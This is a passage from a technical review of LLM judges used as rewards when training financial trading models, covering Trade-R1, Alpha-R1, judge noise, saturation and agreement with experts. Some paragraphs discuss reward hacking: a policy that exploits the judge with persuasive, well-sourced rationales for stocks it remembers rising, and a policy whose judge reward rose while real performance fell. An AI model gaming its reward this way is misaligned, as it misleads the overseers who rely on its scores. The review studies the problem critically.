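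| Maximum drawdown | −4.15% | −9.84% ± 1.19 | −10.86% ± 0.11 | −11.97% ± 0.35 | −12.04% ± 0.13 |
| Similarity | – | 0.897 ± 0.166 | 0.437 ± 0.354 | 0.956 ± 0.098 | 0.974 ± 0.060 |
| Hallucination rate | – | 0.019 ± 0.087 | 0.225 ± 0.227 | 0.004 ± 0.030 | 0.001 ± 0.015 |

**US stocks**

| Measure | S&P 500 index | Untrained | Returns only | Additive | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | 10.43% | 16.90% ± 4.01 | 12.63% ± 1.23 | 11.40% ± 2.75 | 15.34% ± 4.29 |
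| Sharpe ratio | 2.415 | 2.181 ± 0.420 | 1.712 ± 0.165 | 1.473 ± 0.382 | 1.951 ± 0.499 |
| Maximum drawdown | −2.98% | −5.06% ± 0.85 | −5.61% ± 0.38 | −5.88% ± 0.54 | −5.40% ± 0.82 |
| Similarity | – | 0.774 ± 0.284 | 0.659 ± 0.353 | 0.758 ± 0.312 | 0.777 ± 0.308 |
| Hallucination rate | – | 0.069 ± 0.176 | 0.141 ± 0.260 | 0.092 ± 0.211 | 0.080 ± 0.191 |

In the Chinese market, training on returns alone raised the return by five percentage points and roughly halved the similarity score. Adding the judge kept similarity high without clearly lowering returns. The asymmetric policy returned only 0.14 points more than the returns-only policy, far less than the variation between runs. The additive policy returned 1.76 points more, which is more suggestive of a real difference, but with five runs each it could also be due to chance.

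The untrained model returned 32.60%, so most of the trained policies' lead over the CSI 300 did not come from training. The index also had a higher Sharpe ratio than every trained policy. The trained policies returned about twice as much as the index, but their maximum drawdown was nearly three times as large.

In the US, all three kinds of training lowered the average return. The asymmetric policy returned 15.34%, the most of the three, but the untrained model returned 16.90%, with a higher Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown. These differences are small relative to the spread, so they don't show whether the asymmetric rule helped or did harm. Sun and colleagues say the result demonstrates superior generalisation across markets, but this applies only in comparison with the other trained policies, and even then the lead over the returns-only policy is 2.71 points with a standard error of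 about 2.

The standard deviations also omit an important source of uncertainty, because all the runs covered the same four months. Those months contain only about eight non-overlapping ten-day periods, far too few to distinguish skill from luck. Sun and colleagues kept the test short so that it would fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, and they acknowledge that the method has not been tested over several full market cycles.

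### What the similarity scores establish

Sun and colleagues name no evaluation judge other than Doubao-seed-1.8, so the reported similarity scores almost certainly come from the model that supplied the reward. The judge is still an independent measure of the returns-only policy, which never trained on its scores. The fall in that policy's similarity score from 0.897 to 0.437 is therefore good evidence that training on returns alone damaged something the judge can detect. The other two policies were trained to raise the score, so their rise above 0.95 may reflect better reasoning, better adaptation to the judge, or both.

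The hallucination rate would be a useful second measure if it came from something other than the training judge, but the judge probably produced it too. Sun and colleagues do not define the rate or say what computed it. If the reported spreads describe variation between outputs, the rate isn't the share of outputs containing an invention, because a yes-or-no label with an average of 0.225 would have a standard deviation of about 0.42, nearly twice the reported 0.227. An average of fractions, such as the share of unsupported claims in each output, would fit better.

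The US scores suggest that part of the improvement was specific to the training data. The asymmetric rule raised similarity by 0.077 in China but by only 0.003 in the US, where the hallucination rate was slightly higher than the untrained model's. The change of language may explain some of this gap. Still, the asymmetric policy scored well above the returns-only policy in both markets. The judge seems to have prevented the damage that training on returns alone would have done, but there is less evidence that it improved reasoning beyond the untrained model's level.

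On Chinese stocks, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.897, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.818, DeepSeek-R1 0.575 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.543. The small model seems unlikely to have been the best financial analyst of the four, which raises doubt about what the score measures. The larger models may have drawn on general market news, which the judge wouldn't receive if the passages did not name the chosen stocks. The judge could then score a broader argument as unsupported.

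High similarity scores did not go with high returns either. On US stocks, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest similarity of any model, 0.471, and the highest return, 21.30%. Four months of returns cannot show that its reasoning was better, but they give no reason to treat similarity as a proxy for investment skill.

Sun and colleagues also tested a policy whose judge received the full briefing instead of selected passages. It returned 26.45% in China, compared with 37.76% for the two-stage version and 32.60% for the untrained model. Its similarity score was 0.807, lower than before training. The researchers attribute these results to the judge's difficulty with long texts. If they scored each policy with its own version of the judge, the two policies' similarity scores aren't directly comparable. But the 11-point gap in their returns is much larger than the gap between any two reward formulas, which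 suggests that selecting evidence deserves at least as much attention as the formula.

Trade-R1 stopped training at a fixed step to limit the cost, without waiting for it to converge. The paper leaves open whether the policy would learn subtle ways to exploit the judge if trained for longer. The reported results can't settle this, because a policy that had begun to do so would also have a high similarity score. For instance, if the policy remembered that a stock had done well, it could write a well-sourced case for that stock and earn high marks on all three components.

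### Whether the score separates skill from luck

Sun and colleagues support the asymmetric rule with a mathematical argument about noise. They write a return as

*r* = *r\** + *ξ*

where *r\** is the part that the reasoning justifies and *ξ* is random noise with variance *σ*². If a gain comes from luck, *r\** is close to zero. They expect *s* to be close to zero as well, because the explanation cannot account for the profit. The asymmetric rule then multiplies the return by 0.5, and since variance scales with the square of the factor, it falls to 0.25*σ*².

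Trade-R1 describes this as damping the reward by 75%, but a factor of 0.5 halves the reward and reduces its variance by 75%. It also halves the signal and the noise together, so their ratio in that answer stays the same. The rule can improve training only by giving such answers less weight than others whose returns contain more signal.

That requires the judge to give lucky trades low scores, but the judge is given only the evidence, the reasoning and the decision. It can therefore catch a lucky trade only when the trade is poorly argued. Suppose the policy recommends a company because its sales are rising, and the share price jumps a week later after an unexpected takeover bid. The judge would give the recommendation the same score whether or not the bid came.

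The rule amplifies the noise in those well-argued gains. At *s* = 1 the factor is 1.5, which makes the variance 2.25 times as large as with returns alone. A loss is unchanged at *s* = 1 but doubled when *s* is near zero, so the variance of a badly argued loss quadruples. Sun and colleagues present this doubling as a penalty for hallucination, but it also doubles the effect of bad luck.

Under GRPO, if every answer in a group makes a gain and has a similarity near zero, the rule halves all the rewards, which leaves the advantages the same as with returns alone. Damping therefore works only when similarity varies within the group. Such variation may be uncommon late in training, as average similarity in China reached 0.974 with a standard deviation of only 0.060. At that point, differences in return decide most of the ranking, and the judge mainly penalises the occasional answer with badly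 flawed reasoning.

The argument also assumes that the quality of reasoning explains a meaningful part of returns. *The Price of Thought* (2026) tested a related assumption by varying how much reasoning models did while keeping the information, prompt and trading rule fixed. The portfolio bought the ten stocks a model ranked highest and bet against the ten it ranked lowest. More reasoning changed the rankings and the selected stocks but brought no reproducible improvement in returns after costs. This result is a reason not to assume that reasoning and returns are linked, but it doesn't refute the argument for Trade-R1, because the experiment varied the amount of reasoning and not its coherence.

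### Alpha-R1 and other follow-ups

Sun and colleagues last revised their paper in January 2026, according to an April listing in IDEAS, an index of economics papers. No independent team appears to have replicated the work. The closest follow-up is Alpha-R1, which Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) released in December 2025 and later revised to cite Trade-R1. Six of the eight people who wrote Trade-R1 also worked on Alpha-R1.

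Alpha-R1 chooses *factors*, formulas that score stocks by properties such as recent price movements or trading volume. Each day, a policy based on Qwen3-8B reads descriptions of 40 factors along with market news and selects up to ten that suit current conditions. A fixed linear model uses the selected factors to predict returns, and the system buys the ten stocks with the highest predictions. The market reward is the portfolio's return minus the index's return after costs, in percentage points, normally measured over five days.

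The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, looks for contradictions, confused language, invented content, repetition and other irrationalities. It gives a penalty from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10 to get *P*. The adjusted reward is

reward = *r* − |*r*| × *P*

If we treat 1 − *P* as the similarity score *s*, Alpha-R1's formula gives *r* × *s* for a gain and *r* × (2 − *s*) for a loss. The loss rule is the same as in Trade-R1's asymmetric formula. For gains, Alpha-R1 drops the extra 0.5, so weak reasoning reduces the reward by a larger proportion. A 4% gain with a similarity of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8, while a 2% gain with a similarity of 0.9 gets 1.8. Trade-R1 would reward them equally. A gain with completely incoherent reasoning gets no reward, and gains and losses count equally when the reasoning is perfect, so the formula does not favour risky picks among coherent answers.

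Jiang and colleagues are also more cautious about what their judge measures. They call it a consistency regulariser and say it does not verify whether the factors will be profitable or whether the explanation reflects the policy's actual computation. Three reviewers with master's-level finance training scored a sample without knowing which model had written each answer or how the trades had turned out. Jiang and colleagues report "high directional agreement" with the judge but give no figures.

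When Trade-R1 trained a policy without the judge, the number of factors the policy selected fell from about ten to about two. The paper interprets this as a collapse to minimal selections with no real rationale. However, a short list of factors isn't necessarily bad, and the paper did not test how the resulting portfolio performed, so it does not claim that the judge raises returns.

The full system returned 47.87% on the S&P 500 in 2025, compared with 19.34% for holding the index and 12.85% for the untrained policy. On the CSI 300, it returned 40.57%, compared with 22.16% for the index and 15.44% for the untrained policy. Unlike in Trade-R1's US test, the trained system clearly earned more than the untrained policy, but the gain can't be attributed to the judge because there is no trading result for the version without it.

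The longer test is an improvement, although it still covers only one year and includes the four months that Sun and colleagues used. The deflated Sharpe ratio estimates the probability of genuine skill after allowing for the number of strategies tried. Under the researchers' most conservative count, it was between 0.39 and 0.85, below the usual threshold of 0.95. One conventional trading algorithm in the same comparison returned 55.74% on small US companies and lost 8.03% on small Chinese ones, which suggests how much a single year's results can vary.

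Other researchers have tried to make market rewards more informative without having a judge assess the reasoning. *FinSMART* (2026) trains a model to predict whether news is good or bad for a stock. A prediction earns a positive reward only if it meets two market conditions, one of which is that the stock's return minus the S&P 500's return on the day of publication exceeds a threshold. This filters out small movements and gains that merely follow the market. It can't filter out luck that affects one company, such as the takeover bid, but the rule is transparent and a policy can't satisfy it with persuasive text. In *Reasoning through Verifiable Forecast Actions*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) base their consistency reward on forecasts that a program can verify.

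*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* comes closer to testing whether a judge's opinion of the process predicts financial results. Three judges score five-day stretches of a forecasting system's decisions on six aspects, such as whether it adapts promptly when volatility rises. Low scores reduce the reward. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the 20-day Sharpe ratio. Three rounds of training with this penalty reduced the average one-day forecast error from 0.61% to 0.54% over 2,267 trading days.

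However, the records the judges read include the system's forecast error and directional accuracy over the previous 20 days. The judges may therefore have scored the process partly by its recent success, which would raise the correlation. The component that learns from the penalty also adjusts only two numerical settings and writes no explanation, so unlike Trade-R1's policy, it cannot raise its score through more persuasive prose.

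## Testing whether the scores are stable enough to train on

Training with Trade-R1's asymmetric reward narrowed the spread of similarity scores across outputs on Chinese stocks, but this doesn't show how much one output's score would change if the judge scored it again. If that change is as large as the real differences among a group's answers, GRPO will reinforce some answers and discourage others more or less by chance.

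*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) applies two terms from measurement theory to LLM judges. Random error lowers a judge's reliability, and systematic error lowers its validity. Scoring the same outputs repeatedly measures only reliability.

### Measuring the noise

A developer can sample eight answers to each of 100 prompts from the current policy and have the judge score every answer five times, using the same settings as in training. This takes 4,000 judge calls. The noise variance is the variance of the five scores for one answer, averaged over all the answers. For each prompt, the variance among the eight answers' mean scores, minus a fifth of the noise variance, estimates how much the judge's scores vary because of differences between the answers.

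*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large language models, uses this kind of comparison to screen judges. Experts still check whether a reward reflects the intended preference, but they can't repeat that review after every change to the prompt, rubric or model. The noise test is an easy first check on each new version.

The developer then rescores the answers after changing one thing at a time:

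- the wording of the judge's prompt, with the criteria unchanged
- the scale, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 10
- the order in which the judge receives the evidence, reasoning and decision
- the version of the judge
- the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the judge picks its words

Each change to the judge's instructions should be compared with a rerun that changes nothing. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) held the prompts and responses of a general benchmark fixed and found that an unchanged rerun moved the total score by only about a point but altered 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts. Telling the judge that it was assessing a coding assistant raised that share by 3.8 percentage points. Without the rerun, a developer might have blamed the new wording for changes that would mostly have happened anyway. Asking the judge for just a label had a much larger effect, altering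 28.2 percentage points more of the outcomes than the unchanged rerun did.

A company that hosts a judge may also update it during training. For exam scoring, *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends rescoring one fixed set of responses in every scoring period, so that a change in the students isn't mistaken for a change in the model. A fixed set would work for training too, but the developer also needs new answers from the policy, because its outputs change.

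Differences between judges need a separate test. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, ran its main judge three times on the same solutions and separately compared it with five other judges.

### Reliability within a group

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

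Suppose that early in training, the true quality of the answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances are 0.0225 and 0.0025, so the reliability is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.90.

As the policy improves, it stops writing the worst explanations and its answers become more alike. If the true spread falls to 0.03 while the noise stays the same, the reliability is 0.0009 / 0.0034, or 0.26. Reliability is lower even though the judge is no worse, because the true differences between answers are now smaller than its noise. The observed scores partly hide this problem because their spread is √0.0034, or about 0.058, nearly twice the true spread.

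Averaging four independent calls divides the noise variance by four, to 0.000625, and raises the reliability to 0.59. The table below also shows the probability that an answer one standard deviation from its group's mean gets an advantage with the right sign, a measure taken from *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*. The values assume groups of eight and independent, normally distributed errors.

| Stage | True spread | Noise per call | Calls averaged | Reliability | Right sign |
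|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 99.9% |
| Late | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.26 | 74% |
| Late | 0.03 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.59 | 90% |
| Late | 0.03 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.85 | 99% |

Restoring reliability to 0.90 would take 25 judge calls per answer, or 200 for a group of eight. At some point it makes more sense to stop training or switch to a judge that can tell good answers apart.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating reliability as a measure of the judge's ability, because it also depends on how widely the scored answers vary in quality. A developer should repeat the test on new outputs as training proceeds.

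### Why GRPO magnifies the noise

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, scores that differ only by noise still produce full-sized advantages. Suppose four explanations are equally good and should all score 0.95, but the judge gives them 0.97, 0.93, 0.99 and 0.91. The standard deviation is 0.032, and the advantages are 0.63, −0.63, 1.26 and −1.26. These advantages come entirely from noise, yet they are about as large as those in the first section's example, where the scores ran from 0.5 to 0.9.

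In the reliability example, noise of 0.05 amounts to 0.32 of a standard deviation early in training and 0.86 late in training. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the minimum noise.

One remedy is to subtract the group's mean score but not divide by the standard deviation, so that groups whose scores differ little produce small updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved both the quality and the variety of a policy's writing when the reward came from a noisy learned model. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

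*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes a more extreme case. Its reward was the average of many people's votes on a recommendation, and dividing by the group's standard deviation could give a single vote out of 40 the same weight as a unanimous vote. One 3-billion-parameter policy diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL distance from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoided this. Dividing by the group's standard deviation still helped in experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, so removing it isn't always an improvement.

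### When nearly every answer gets the same score

A judge that gives every answer 1.0 on every reading is perfectly repeatable but useless for training, a problem called saturation. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses how saturation affects a reward that combines a judge with a rule.

Their policy writes a plan for solving a programming or mathematics problem. A second language model, the executor, turns the plan into a solution and does not change during training. For programming, a program then tests the solution. The reward is

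reward = 0.5 × test result + 0.5 × *s* × (*q* − *q*₀)

where *s* is the quality score for the plan, *q* is the executor's probability of success with the plan, and *q*₀ is its probability without one. A plan that reads well but doesn't help the executor earns nothing for its quality.

If the judge gives every plan in the group the same score *c*, the expected reward becomes

0.5 × (1 + *c*) × *q* − 0.5 × *c* × *q*₀

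The value of *q*₀ depends only on the problem, so it is the same for every plan in the group, and 1 + *c* is a positive constant. The reward therefore ranks the plans by *q* alone, as a reward based only on the tests would. This is the paper's lemma on constant judge scores.

The same reasoning applies to Trade-R1. Under its additive rule, a constant similarity score cancels out of the advantages. Under its asymmetric rule, a constant score can change the weight of gains relative to losses, but the answers still rank by return.

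Han and colleagues normally use a specially trained scoring model for *s*. In one experiment, they instead prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same rubric. Of 600 scores logged during training, 573 were exactly 1.0, and the average was 0.990. After training with these scores, the policy, also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged 51.5% on four programming benchmarks. It averaged 50.5% before training, 52.3% when trained on test results alone, and 54.9% when trained with the usual scoring model.

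The prompted judge added nothing to the tests, as the lemma predicts, and the result was 0.7 points lower. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the scores, but they report no spread between runs, so it could also be chance. Saturation may not explain the whole gap between the prompted judge and the trained scoring model. The trained model learned from groups containing one good solution and several deliberately flawed versions of it, so its training included the kind of comparison that GRPO requires. On held-out mathematics problems, it ranked the good version above a flawed one in 99.15% of pairs, but those flaws came from the same procedure as the ones in its training data.

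### How repeatable judges are in practice

The closest evidence from finance is about forecasting and research, not judging rationales. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 responses to a survey of CFOs. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between responses, and only 4% was between repeated calls for the same response.

Longer analyses were less stable. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI agents decide whether simulated data contained a pattern that predicted returns. For the three most consistent models, two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. With Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on only 15% of the samples with a weak real pattern. A financial judge that reasons at length before giving a score may have the same problem, but nobody has shown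 this directly.

Results from studies of judges in other fields vary widely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) rescored answers to 29 questions. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) covers 996 short answers marked from 0 to 4. *ListQA* (2026) has a judge compare lists of facts with reference lists, and *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) uses essays from the Thai bar exam. The intraclass correlation in the table is a form of the reliability ratio. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

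| Study | Judge | Scorings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4o-mini | 50 | Intraclass correlation 0.58 |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | Intraclass correlation 0.77 |
| *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* | GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen | 3 | Intraclass correlation 0.935 to 0.977; 36% to 72% exact agreement |
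| *ListQA* | GPT-OSS-120B, temperature 0.7 | 5 | 86% to 90% of items scored identically every time |
| *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, temperature 0 | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.998, 0.945 and 0.877 |

These judges may still be too unreliable for GRPO, because their high reliability figures for short answers come from comparing 996 answers of very different quality. If the answers in a GRPO group differed only a fifth as much in quality, the same noise would reduce a reliability of 0.935 to about 0.37.

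A stable average can also hide changes in individual scores. In ListQA, a model's average score moved by at most 0.0017 between runs, even though at least a tenth of the individual scores changed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that repeated scoring was precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not models ranked next to each other. Errors on thousands of items largely cancel in an average, but a GRPO group has perhaps eight answers, and each answer's advantage depends directly on its own score.

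### What reduces the variation

Lowering the temperature is the simplest way to make scores more repeatable. Earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Some variation remains even at 0. In the Thai bar study, only Claude was close to deterministic, and in the exam-scoring tests, a fine-tuned Llama model repeated its scores perfectly while GPT-4 did not. Developers who need identical scores may therefore have to run the judge on their own machines.

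Where the software supports it, a fixed random seed makes the judge repeat the same random choices. Neither a fixed seed nor a low temperature makes the score more accurate. If the judge's average score for an explanation is 0.80 but one fixed setting always gives 0.72, the 0.08 error remains, and rescoring at that setting can't reveal it. The policy also writes each answer in new words, so a small change in phrasing may produce a different error. To measure this, the developer should have the judge score several paraphrases of the same answer.

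Liu and colleagues' probability-weighted scores remove the randomness of sampling the final score. They should also help with saturation, because a judge that assigns 90% probability to a 9 and 10% to an 8 returns 8.9 instead of 9. However, if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning can still vary between runs and change the probabilities.

A coarser scale hides small variations in the scores, but also small real differences between answers. With steps of 0.25, scores of 0.90 and 0.95 both round to 1, but 0.85 rounds to 0.75, so a change of 0.05 near a boundary can become a change of 0.25. Yes-or-no criteria have the same weakness when an answer barely meets one. Developers can drop criteria that produce unstable verdicts. For financial reports, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) does this by keeping only the criteria on which three different models agree.

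Averaging repeated scores has its clearest effect on random noise. For the short answers, the average of three scorings had a reliability of 0.977 to 0.992, compared with 0.935 to 0.977 for a single scoring. Averaging helps only if the scores have different errors, so averaging four identical scores at temperature 0 achieves nothing. It would be better to word the prompt differently in each of the four calls to the judge.

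Han and colleagues estimated how much a plan helped by averaging the executor's results over several attempts, but using more attempts did not always improve training. The policy scored 53.8% with one attempt, 54.9% with three and 53.2% with five. They suggest that averaging five attempts smoothed away useful differences between plans. But averaging shouldn't remove real differences in the probability of success, so the drop seems at least as likely to be due to chance.

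### Training on noisy rewards

Training may tolerate some noise, because a policy learns from thousands of groups and random errors push it in different directions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by training Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, each checked by three tests. They reversed some of the test results during training, then evaluated the policy on 90 other problems without reversing any results.

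In the main experiment, the researchers reversed every result in a randomly chosen share of the groups. When they corrupted up to 20% of groups, the final scores, averaged over two late evaluations, stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% achieved without corruption. The loss was about two points at 30% and became substantial at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% corruption, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

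The mathematics explains why this kind of noise does little harm. Reversing every result in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

At 20%, the average signal the policy receives is still 60% as strong as the clean signal and points in the right direction. The derivation ignores a small penalty for badly formatted programs and the clipping of large updates.

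An LLM judge is more likely to misread one explanation than to reverse a whole group, and errors in individual answers did more damage. All the corrupted runs below have an error rate of 10%.

| What Plesner and colleagues reversed | Runs | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 88.4% |
| All results in a group | 6 | 88.3% |
| One test's results across a group | 2 | 88.1% |
| All results for one program | 2 | 86.3% |
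| Individual results | 2 | 85.2% |

These gaps are only suggestive, because most rows have just two runs and there are only 90 problems. But they fit the theory, since an error in one answer can change the ranking within its group.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a final score of 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller judge accepted were wrong. With only one run per judge, the comparison doesn't establish which errors caused the decline.

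Other results conflict with the reassuring ones. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2026 rebuttal, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, in which Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang argue that noise does reduce performance. Their paper responds to a finding that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with incorrect rewards. If that finding is right, experiments on Qwen may exaggerate how much noise other models can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a Llama model that collapsed at 30% noise, which is consistent with this. Random error probably just slows learning if it is moderate, changes from one reading to the next and still gives better answers higher rewards on average. However, nobody has measured a safe level for financial rationales.

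### Why consistent error does not average out

Plesner and colleagues sampled new errors each time the policy returned to a problem. A judge with a fixed preference makes the same error every time, so calling it repeatedly or training for longer does not cancel the error.

Such a preference can even make a judge look more reliable. Take the late-training example, with a true spread of 0.03 and noise of 0.05, and suppose the judge adds 0.1 whenever an explanation cites a company filing. If half the answers cite one, regardless of their quality, the bonus adds 0.0025 to the variance that stays the same between readings, raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0034. The reliability then appears to be 0.0034 / 0.0059, or 0.58, instead of 0.26, and averaging four calls raises it to 0.84. But only 26% of the stable variance reflects quality, and the rest comes from the bonus for citing filings.

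*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly found that nine of twelve judges marking essays reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single scoring, but their scores were wrong in directions specific to each judge. Repeated scoring, in the paper's words, "sharpens a biased estimate". *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) treats agreement between repeated scores separately from agreement with people. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) applies the same principle to investment rationales by requiring separate evidence of what a reproducible score measures.

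## Testing the judge against financial experts and for bias

Developers usually check what a judge's scores measure by comparing them with experts' grades. Besides the small comparisons behind Fin-R1, five recent financial studies did this. None of the five used the judge to train a policy, but they are the best available evidence of how well a language model can grade in place of a finance professional.

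*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy et al., 2026) graded financial models that AI systems had built in spreadsheets. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou et al., 2026) and *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) graded reports by research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write up what they find. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding et al., 2026) covered 29 kinds of financial task in a benchmark called CNFinBench. *Fund2Persona* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) compared imitations of fund managers' commentary, as well as simulated conversations between advisers and investors.

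| Study | Judge | Human grades | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | Outputs for 10 tasks | Correlation 0.204 without a rubric, 0.627 with one |
| Li and colleagues | Several language models | 36 samples from 25 experts, covering 15 questions | Rank correlation 0.643; same preference in 72.9% of pairs |
| Haque and colleagues | GPT-5 | 32 reports, eight experts | 80.0% agreement on pairs; correlation 0.67 |
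| Park and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Mini | 150 judgements per task from 15 people | Same first choice of five in 52.7% of cases; same choice of two in 78.7% |
| Ding and colleagues | Panels of three language models | 10% of the open-ended answers, three experts | Cohen's kappa 0.74, possibly between the experts |

### How far judges agree with finance professionals

When the judge in FrontierFinance has a rubric, its grades have a correlation of 0.627 with the human grades and so account for about 39% of their variation. Krumdick and colleagues do not state how many outputs the correlation covers. If it covers the 20 outputs that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 produced for the ten tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.84.

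The two versions of the judge differed in more than the rubric. Without the rubric, the judge gave a single score out of 100 based on a short guide by someone with no financial expertise, whereas with it, the judge applied expert-written criteria one category at a time. The human graders used the same rubric, so some of the extra agreement between them and the judge may come from both assessing the same things.

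People applied that rubric far more consistently than the judge did. The graders' scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's and 0.986 with each other's. The graders were trained financial annotators, and a finance analyst guided them and checked their scorecards. This probably raised both correlations, but the graders' scores still gave the judge a clear standard to match.

The judge was also too generous. It gave Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% across all 25 tasks. Human graders gave it 61.8% on the ten tasks they checked, and thought that six of its ten spreadsheets would be quicker to rebuild than to correct. GRPO would cancel out the excess if it were uniform, but generosity also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. The judge gave GPT-5.4 an average of 97.4% for discounted cash flow valuations, which leaves little room to reward a better valuation. Human graders gave the two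 they checked 78.7% and 70.5%.

Experts agree less with one another about research reports. Li and colleagues had experts grade five agents' reports on the same question. Two experts' rankings had an average correlation of 0.638, and they preferred the same report in 71.1% of pairs. The LLM judges agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. Because experts disagree, even a judge that matched their underlying consensus perfectly would have a correlation of only about √0.638, or 0.80, with any one expert.

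The judges' scores differed by an average of 5.83 points out of 100, while the experts' scores differed by 15.36. Li and colleagues conclude that language models offer "super-human scoring stability", which goes well beyond their evidence. Different models can give similar scores because they share the same habits or use less of the scale. Judges that gave every report between 70 and 75 would never differ by more than five points, however much the reports varied in quality. The sample is also small, and it is selective because the researchers discarded cases where the experts' intraclass correlation was below zero. Even after this exclusion, the judges' rank correlation with the experts had a standard deviation of 0.227.

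Agreement with experts can depend heavily on which model is the judge. Haque and colleagues gave three models the same reports and instructions as the experts. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 80.0% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31.2%. Because the researchers picked GPT-5 for its performance on this sample, its agreement on new reports would probably be a little lower.

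Gemini and GPT-5 differed widely in pairwise agreement with the experts, but their correlations with the experts were close, at 0.61 and 0.67. The grades had only four levels, so part of the gap in pairwise agreement may come from ties. For reports by one of the agents, Sonnet 4's pairwise agreement was zero and Haque and colleagues give no correlation. This would happen if Sonnet 4 had given all eight reports the same grade, which would leave GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

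One of Park and colleagues' tasks resembles a reward based on a reference answer. The judge ranks five memos by how closely they match the views in a fund manager's actual commentary. It picked the same best memo as the human evaluator in 52.7% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. If the judge were supplying the reward, then in almost half of the cases the largest advantage would go to a memo that the evaluator hadn't put first. When choosing the better of two advisory conversations, the judge and the evaluator agreed 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only five of the 15 evaluators worked in finance, and the study does not report their results separately.

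CNFinBench's kappa of 0.74 is harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues describe it as agreement between experts and language models, but their appendix describes an average over pairs of annotators, with values from 0.64 to 0.84. The kappa may therefore measure how much the three professionals agreed with each other about whether the judges' scores were reasonable, rather than how much they agreed with the judges.

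### Agreement between judges

Comparing judges with each other costs developers much less than comparing them with experts. In CNFinBench, different judges' rankings of the tested models had a median correlation of 0.80. The 22 models ranged from GPT-5 to small finance-tuned models that scored zero on several tasks, which made much of the ranking easy. In ICBCBench, where judges ranked five reports on the same question, their rankings had a correlation of 0.662 with each other, barely higher than their correlation with the experts' rankings.

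Comparing two LLM judges is an easy way to catch a bad one, since strong disagreement means at least one is wrong. Agreement is poor grounds for approving either, because both may be rewarding the same irrelevant feature.

When Ding and colleagues also reworded their judges' prompts, scores changed by an average of 3.60 points, but the ranking of six models hardly changed (median correlation 0.96). On a scale from 0 to 1, 3.60 points is 0.036, slightly more than the spread of true quality in the late-training example of the previous section. The change would do no harm if it were the same for every answer in a group, but a stable ranking of six models doesn't show that rewording affects all answers equally.

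### Why these figures flatter a training judge

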